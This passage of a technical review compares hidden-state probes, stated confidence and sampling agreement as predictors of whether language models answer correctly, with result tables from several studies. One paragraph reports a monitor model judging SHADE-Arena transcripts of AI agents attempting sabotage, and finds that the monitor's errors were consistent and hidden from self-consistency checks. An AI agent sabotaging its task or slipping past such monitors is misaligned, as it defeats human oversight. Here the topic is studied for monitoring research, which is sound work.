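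Seo and colleagues call the combination a stable and effective direction, but their measure of self-awareness leaves out methods that use confidence alone, so it doesn't show these two losses. An operator who expects new subjects might do better with one-word confidence, or with a combination weighted using graded questions from several held-out subjects. Either option requires running the model on a second version of the prompt.

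The gains also combine the effects of the probabilities and the second prompt. Testing the same network with probabilities from the normal prompt partly separates the two. It scored 79.10 on the original Mintaka questions, against 77.09 for the probe, so most of the gain there didn't depend on the one-word instruction. On ParaRel's unseen domains it scored 73.08, about halfway between the probe and the full combination.

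Snyder and colleagues had earlier trained one classifier on the full distribution, the activations, the attention scores and a measure of each input token's influence. It did no better than classifiers trained on just one of these, and they suggest that its size and mixed design made it harder to train. Adding thirty selected probabilities gives a classifier far fewer inputs than adding the probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

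### Verdicts on program code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs for each problem. They then prompted each model with a problem and one of its own programs, and told it to reply only Yes or No to whether the program was correct. Both predictors come from the last token of this prompt. Confidence is the probability of the reply at that token, and the probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of one layer.

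From this position, they predicted whether the verdict is right and whether the program passes its tests. The verdict prediction is made before the model answers, though the prompt includes text that the model generated. The test prediction is made when the program already exists, so the evidence on programs is only indirectly relevant to predicting a model's behavior before it writes.

The table gives AUROCs, averaged over Python, C++ and Java, for classifiers trained on one language and tested on the same language or another.

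| Prediction | Confidence, same language | Probe, same language | Confidence, new language | Probe, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right, Qwen3-Coder | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.643 | 0.668 |
| Verdict is right, gpt-oss | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.536 | 0.668 |
| Program passes, Qwen3-Coder | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.755 | 0.790 |
| Program passes, gpt-oss | 0.696 | 0.859 | 0.691 | 0.693 |

When tested in the language it was trained on, the probe ranks better than confidence by 0.12 to 0.23. In a new language, it keeps a clear lead only on gpt-oss's verdicts. Its 0.035 lead on Qwen3-Coder's programs isn't statistically significant. Campos and colleagues report that confidence loses almost nothing in a new language, but it had little room to change because only its temperature is fitted and both columns average over the same three languages.

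Changing the benchmark hurt the probe more. Campos and colleagues trained the probe for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on the algorithmic puzzles in LiveCodeBench and tested it on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. The probe scored 0.480 and confidence scored 0.552. When they swapped the training and test benchmarks, the probe scored 0.516 and confidence scored 0.669. As in the tests on unseen trivia domains, a predictor with almost nothing to fit did better after the shift.

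Another of their methods gives the probe six numbers, more than the single first-token probability but far fewer than the thousands in the full hidden state. It searches the hidden state for six directions that control the verdict, so that copying the values along them from one judging prompt into another makes the second verdict match the first. A probe restricted to these six numbers scored 0.728 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language, ahead of both the full probe (0.668) and confidence (0.643). Probes on six random directions did no better than the full probe, so a small input alone doesn't explain the gain. It also matters that these six numbers affect the answer, as the first-token probability does. For gpt-oss, however, the six-number probe scored 0.646, slightly below the full probe.

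Another test probed the hidden state at the end of the original problem, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe predicted whether a program would pass with an AUROC of 0.891 in the same language, about the same as a probe with access to the finished program (0.886). In a new language it scored 0.755. In the main comparison, the probability of Yes, which can be measured only after the program is written, scored 0.759 in the same language and 0.755 in a new one. The pre-code probe thus ranked programs better in the same language and about equally well in a new one, although the two comparisons may not use exactly the same programs. For gpt-oss, the probe scored slightly higher than the probability of Yes in the same language (0.720 against 0.696) and slightly lower in a new one (0.669 against 0.691).

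The prompt-final probe gives every program for a problem the same forecast, so its score depends entirely on how well it ranks problems. Campos and colleagues conclude that much of what their predictors detect is which problems the model tends to solve. The probability of a program's first token would be a less useful comparison for the probe, because programs tend to begin in a few standard ways.

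### A probe trained to detect something else

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) report what at first looks like a much larger advantage for probes. They replaced an earlier answer in multi-turn arithmetic problems with a wrong one, then had five small Qwen and Llama models continue (counting one model twice, because it ran both with and without written reasoning). A linear probe distinguished prompts with the planted error from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985. The best measure based on token probabilities scored between 0.574 and 0.694, depending on the model.

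The probe uses the hidden state at the last prompt token or an average over the whole prompt, while the token measures summarize the probabilities of tokens that the model generated afterwards. The label is whether the prompt contains a planted error, which is a property of the prompt alone and not a behavior of the model. Anyone could find the error by checking the arithmetic.

When Goel and colleagues used the same probe scores to predict whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer on a problem that the model otherwise solved, the AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53. For the two Llama models, the average gap between the top two token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.585 and 0.621. But the probe was trained to detect errors, so there is no reason its score should also predict these failures. A probe trained on the failures themselves would have been the relevant comparison.

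The failure scores are also imprecise. The published percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, of which the models solved 11 to 27 without the planted error. With so few possible failures, the margin of error is about 0.1 or more, so these results can't show that either method predicts failure better. The highest-entropy measure has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on both tasks for both Llama models. This would happen if it had the same value for every prompt, which suggests a fault in the calculation.

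### Better ranking with worse calibration

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration as well as ranking. The researchers ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately, allowing only Yes or No, and take the probability of Yes at the last prompt token, before the model writes anything. Their improved score, Internal Confidence, also computes this probability at earlier layers and tokens by applying the model's output matrix to their hidden states. It then takes a weighted average of all the probabilities, with the most weight on the last layer and token. Like a probe, the score uses the model's internals, but it isn't trained on graded answers.

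Chen and colleagues' main comparison has no trained probe. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary probability of Yes ranked questions with an AUROC of 55.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Internal Confidence scored 68.7. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trained direction reached 80.4 on the same scale for the same model and dataset, though with different prompts and grading. Chen and colleagues' results also varied by task. On GSM8K's word problems, an entropy measure scored 66.1 for Llama, slightly above Internal Confidence at 65.7.

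They measure calibration by sorting forecasts into bands, finding the gap in each band between the average forecast and the share of questions answered correctly, and averaging the gaps with more weight on fuller bands. If a model answers 70% of the questions in a band correctly and the forecasts there average 95%, the gap is 25 points. These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B:

| Score | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: calibration error | GSM8K: AUROC | GSM8K: calibration error |
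|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes at the last layer and token | 67.8 | 30.3 | 55.0 | 6.4 |
| Plain average over layers and tokens | 67.0 | 3.5 | 64.0 | 32.4 |
| Internal Confidence | 71.9 | 26.5 | 66.8 | 5.7 |

On TriviaQA, Internal Confidence ranks questions better than the plain average by 4.9 points, but its calibration error is more than seven times as large. On GSM8K, it does better on both measures. Chen and colleagues say the method consistently has a lower calibration error, but the TriviaQA results contradict this.

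Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. With some graded questions, an operator can replace each score with the success rate observed at that score, which preserves the order as long as higher scores still get higher rates. Training adjusts logistic-regression probes in a similar way, because it fits their output probabilities to the grades. They should therefore be reasonably calibrated on familiar questions, but may not be when the subject changes. Kadavath and colleagues found that a classifier trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well but gave poor probabilities. A fair test of calibration would use the same grades to train the probe and adjust the first-token probability, then compare their errors on familiar and new subjects.

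## Probes against stated confidence and repeated sampling

An operator can ask a closed model how confident it is, or compare several of its answers, because both methods use only the text it writes. If the model states its confidence before answering, it has the same information as a probe at the end of the prompt, whereas confidence stated afterwards can also be based on the answer.

### Asking before the answer

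Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked the model for its confidence before it answered, in a separate prompt that told it to reply with only a percentage. Each cell below gives the AUROC of that percentage, then the AUROC of the hidden-state direction they trained on TriviaQA.

| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 / 0.804 | 0.500 / 0.732 | 0.623 / 0.858 | 0.540 / 0.534 |
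| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.580 / 0.826 | 0.694 / 0.880 | 0.913 / 0.835 | 0.598 / 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.643 / 0.758 | 0.758 / 0.842 | 0.517 / 0.837 | 0.513 / 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.619 / 0.735 | 0.577 / 0.879 | 0.499 / 0.847 | 0.503 / 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.570 / 0.796 | 0.705 / 0.880 | 0.617 / 0.782 | 0.525 / 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.515 / 0.734 | 0.554 / 0.840 | 0.500 / 0.844 | 0.577 / 0.578 |

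Stated confidence mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.70. The direction scored higher in 33 of 36 combinations, including every model on birth years and Olympic medals. Two of the three exceptions were on GSM8K, where the direction was close to guessing. The third was on simple arithmetic, where Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did clearly better, scoring 0.913 against the direction's 0.835.

The hidden states do contain the information needed for arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used layer 76 of this model because it worked best on trivia, but the direction scored 0.979 on arithmetic at layer 32. They found layer 32 by comparing scores on the same arithmetic questions, so the figure is somewhat inflated, and an operator without graded arithmetic questions wouldn't know which layer to use. Asking the model for a percentage doesn't require choosing a layer.

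Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence also beat the trivia-trained text classifier on all five new sets of questions. The other models' stated confidence beat it on only one or two sets each. Model size may explain the difference, but the study has only one model this large.

Many of the scores near 0.50 probably come from ties. Suppose a model gives only two confidence levels, 95% and 80%. It gives 95% for 80% of the questions it gets right and for 50% of those it gets wrong. When we pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right one has the higher number in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of pairs, and the two are tied in another 50%. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.65. A finer score that ranked 70% of the tied pairs correctly would raise the AUROC to 0.75. If every question got the same percentage, the AUROC would be 0.50. Ties are also a practical problem for an operator who wants to send the least certain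 tenth of questions to a stronger model, because stated confidence can't separate questions with the same number.

Some models also replied "I don't know" without being asked to express doubt. The questions that drew this reply usually scored lower on the hidden-state direction than questions the models answered wrongly. The direction is therefore consistent with these replies, although the models' stated percentages were poor predictors. Because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues graded "I don't know" as wrong, part of the direction's success comes from predicting when a model will decline to answer.

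### Asking after the answer

Studies that ask for confidence along with the answer tend to report higher scores. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for their best guess and then the probability that it was correct. The stated probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.702 across four question sets. The models and questions differ from those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, so we can't attribute the higher score to when the models were asked for their confidence.

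Kim and Kang then compared these stated probabilities with the average probability of the answer's tokens. They kept each answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability.

| Score for the same answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

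Stated confidence is better than token probability in one context and worse in the other. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better method changed with the context, and the confidence intervals supported both results. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, which alone put token probability slightly ahead on average. After a bare question, much of the probability may go to opening words such as "The".

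Kim and Kang's results make probe studies harder to interpret, although they didn't test a probe themselves. A probe that beats token probability or stated confidence under one prompt may do worse than either under another. A fair comparison therefore needs several prompts for every method.

They also gave the models answers to rate. Stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question. Much of the confidence a model states after answering may therefore reflect the question, which the model could have judged before answering.

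A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three formats on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels such as "certain" or "mostly guessing", or chose between answering and passing. If the formats measured the same thing, they should have ranked the questions similarly. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, and Ghosh and colleagues had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum.

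In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. With a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so a model should answer whenever p is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions. Either the stated confidence was too high or the models didn't act on it. Because most of the confidence values were so close together, they were also of little use for ranking the questions.

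Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken so far. The step count is a crude baseline, like prompt length for a single question.

### Agreement among samples

Suppose we ask a model five times which river flows through Baghdad, sampling with some randomness, and it replies "The Tigris", "Tigris", "It's the Tigris River", "The Euphrates" and "Euphrates". The five replies are all worded differently but give only two answers. Three of the five give the more common answer, the Tigris, so the sampling consistency described at the start, usually called *self-consistency*, is 3/5 = 0.6.

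*Semantic entropy* also groups the replies by meaning, but it measures how widely they spread over all the groups. In its simplest form, with p_g as the share of replies in group g,

semantic entropy = −Σ p_g log₂ p_g.

The semantic entropy in the example is 0.97 bits. Without grouping, each wording would count as a separate answer and the result would be 2.32 bits, which greatly overstates the model's uncertainty. If the last two replies had been "Euphrates" and "Nile", self-consistency would still be 0.6, but semantic entropy would rise to 1.37 bits because the replies would be split among three answers instead of two.

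How well sampling works depends on what we want to predict. If we want to know how often a model will refuse a prompt, we can count refusals among its samples, and the count estimates the refusal rate directly. If the true rate is p and we draw N samples, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For p = 0.7 and N = 5, the standard error is about 0.20, so an estimate of 40% or 100% would be unremarkable. Twenty samples reduce the error to 0.10. Five samples also give only a rough ranking of prompts. If a model refuses one prompt 70% of the time and another 50% of the time, the first will show more refusals in five samples of each only 64% of the time, and the two will tie 20% of the time.

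Rare behaviors are even harder to estimate by sampling. If a model breaks a rule on 2% of its attempts at a prompt, five samples have a 90% chance of containing no violation. A probe may do better here because it learns from many prompts. But extra computation at prediction time doesn't reduce the probe's errors, whereas the sampled rate converges on the true rate as more samples are drawn.

Agreement between repeated samples is only indirect evidence of correctness. A model that always outputs "Euphrates" has a self-consistency of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0, and so does one that always outputs "Tigris", whichever answer is correct.

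Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* when Qwen3.5-9B judged transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether monitors can detect sabotage by AI agents. The model gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the transcripts, and self-consistency predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of only 0.560. When Shi and colleagues graded four of the samples and used those grades to predict the fifth sample's grade, the AUROC was 0.900. The model's errors were therefore mostly stable and predictable, but comparing its answers with one another couldn't reveal them.

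### The three methods on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared a probe, stated confidence and sampling directly. Their probe uses the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model answers. It was trained to predict the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers, specifically whether it would be above or below the median for that model and question set. The probe therefore imitates sampling and may miss the same repeated errors. (They name *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, by Mahaut and colleagues in 2024, as the closest earlier work, since it also compared stated confidence and probes on shared questions.)

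They then converted all three scores into probabilities of a correct answer. These are the results on 842 test questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly:

| Score | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe on the prompt | 0.0500 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.0704 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

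A method has higher resolution when it gives different forecasts to groups of questions with different success rates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and resolution.

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error but the worst resolution and Brier score. After the conversion, its forecasts stayed close to the average success rate for each model and question set. A forecast of 28% for every question would be well calibrated if 28% of the answers were right, but it wouldn't show which answers to trust. The conversion also hides how poorly calibrated the original numbers can be. In Kim and Kang's study, which didn't convert them, stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.433.

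Always forecasting 28% would give a Brier score of 0.202. The probe improves on this by 0.050 and sampling by 0.056, so the probe achieves about 90% of sampling's improvement without drawing any samples. Some of the improvement comes from differences in average difficulty between models and question sets, which the conversion builds into every forecast. Relative to stated confidence, the probe achieves about three quarters of sampling's improvement.

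The remaining difference between the probe and sampling may be due to chance. If their squared errors typically differ by 0.15 on a question, the margin of error on 842 questions is about 0.01, larger than the observed gap of 0.006. The study favors both methods over stated confidence but doesn't clearly show which of the two is better.

A TF-IDF text classifier can also predict when samples will disagree. On the factual questions, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.89, depending on the model and question set, while the probe's was 0.78 to 0.94 at its best layer. The probe scored higher in all 11 comparisons, but each used only about 100 questions, and the probe's best layer was chosen from 21 depths using those same questions. At the first layer where Ghosh and colleagues considered the probe informative, it beat TF-IDF in only 2 of the 11 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics, TF-IDF scored only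 0.50 to 0.63, while the probe scored 0.68 to 0.75.

### Probes that use the finished answer

Shi and colleagues use two probes, one linear and the other a small neural network. Both read the hidden state halfway through the network at the last token of the finished answer. They can draw on everything the model wrote, so their results don't measure how well a probe on the prompt would do.

Shi and colleagues compared the probes with four scores based on the model's output. They did this before and after Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn a score into a probability. Below, "answer frequency" is apparently self-consistency, and "average stated confidence" is the score they call "direct mean". Their "computed confidence" is also based on the model's output.

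| Score | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, scaled | Brier, raw | Brier, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Answer frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Answer entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

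Neither the probes nor the output-based scores are best on every measure. The neural-network probe has the lowest calibration error before scaling. After scaling, three of the four output-based scores have lower calibration error than both probes, and the fourth, answer frequency, is about level with the better probe. The linear probe has the lowest Brier score before and after scaling, though after scaling it leads computed confidence by only 0.003.

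Entropy's very poor raw scores are probably a poor measure of how informative it is. High entropy means the answers disagree, so using it directly as a probability of being correct gets the order backwards. Scaling can correct the order, and entropy then does about as well as the other methods.

The low calibration errors after scaling also call for caution. For commercial models, Shi and colleagues found that output-based scores had errors of 0.04 to 0.09 across all datasets pooled together, but 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets. When datasets are pooled, forecasts that are too high on one can cancel forecasts that are too low on another. An operator with only one kind of task would see the larger errors.

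Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-9B to predict correctness from the question, the written reasoning and the answer. Its AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.698 for agreement among five samples, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.031 to 0.091). On the two safety-related datasets, its AUROC was 0.114 higher than that of five-sample agreement, and the interval excluded zero. The fine-tuned copy needed about a fifth of the computation that sampling did.

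This predictor's score fell to 0.588 without the written reasoning. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input, since the predictor was trained with the reasoning. But like the study of Ouro, the result suggests that a probe on the prompt misses evidence that appears only as the model reasons.

### Accuracy at equal cost

Ghosh and colleagues estimate that ten samples take about ten times as much compute as a single answer. This is reasonable for long answers but can be too high for short ones. With a 150-token prompt and a 10-token answer, one answer involves 160 tokens and ten involve 250, provided the software processes the prompt only once. With the same prompt and 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the totals are 5,150 and 50,150. Repeated sampling therefore adds fairly little compute for trivia, where much of the evidence for probes comes from, but a lot for reasoning.

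Training a probe also requires sampling. For each model and question set, Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of about 300 training questions, or about 3,000 answers in all. An operator who would otherwise sample ten answers per prompt needs nine fewer with the probe, so it takes about 330 prompts to offset the answers sampled for training. If the questions change and the probe needs retraining, the operator has to sample training answers again.

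Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured what additional samples are worth when each includes long reasoning. Three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters answered questions from 17 subjects and stated their confidence with each answer. The researchers averaged the confidence over the samples that gave the most common answer. Their combined score is

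½ × self-consistency + ½ × average stated confidence.

They didn't test a probe. The table gives AUROCs on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Combined | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
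| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Combined | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

With two samples, the combination beats stated confidence by 4 to 11 points for the same compute. It also beats either method alone with eight samples. This is partly because two answers either agree or disagree, so self-consistency can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves many questions tied. Agreement adds 0.25 to the combined score, so stated confidence can reverse the order of two questions only if it differs by more than 0.5. Otherwise it only breaks ties.

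The larger gain in mathematics is uncertain because it depends heavily on AIME, which has only 60 problems here. On AIME, the combination gained 22 points over stated confidence with two samples. On the two larger mathematics sets it gained 4 and 6 points, about the same as in other subjects.

Del and colleagues also say that self-consistency doesn't overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. This is true of the averages in the table, but self-consistency was ahead at eight samples on four of the 17 subjects. It led by 8.3 points on AIME, 7.4 on law, and less than one point on physics and engineering.

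A probe could break the same ties, because it produces a finely graded score from the prompt with almost no extra computation. The two samples would add evidence from the model's reasoning, which the probe lacks. Comparing a probe plus two samples with stated confidence plus two samples would show whether access to the hidden state still helps once a model has answered twice.
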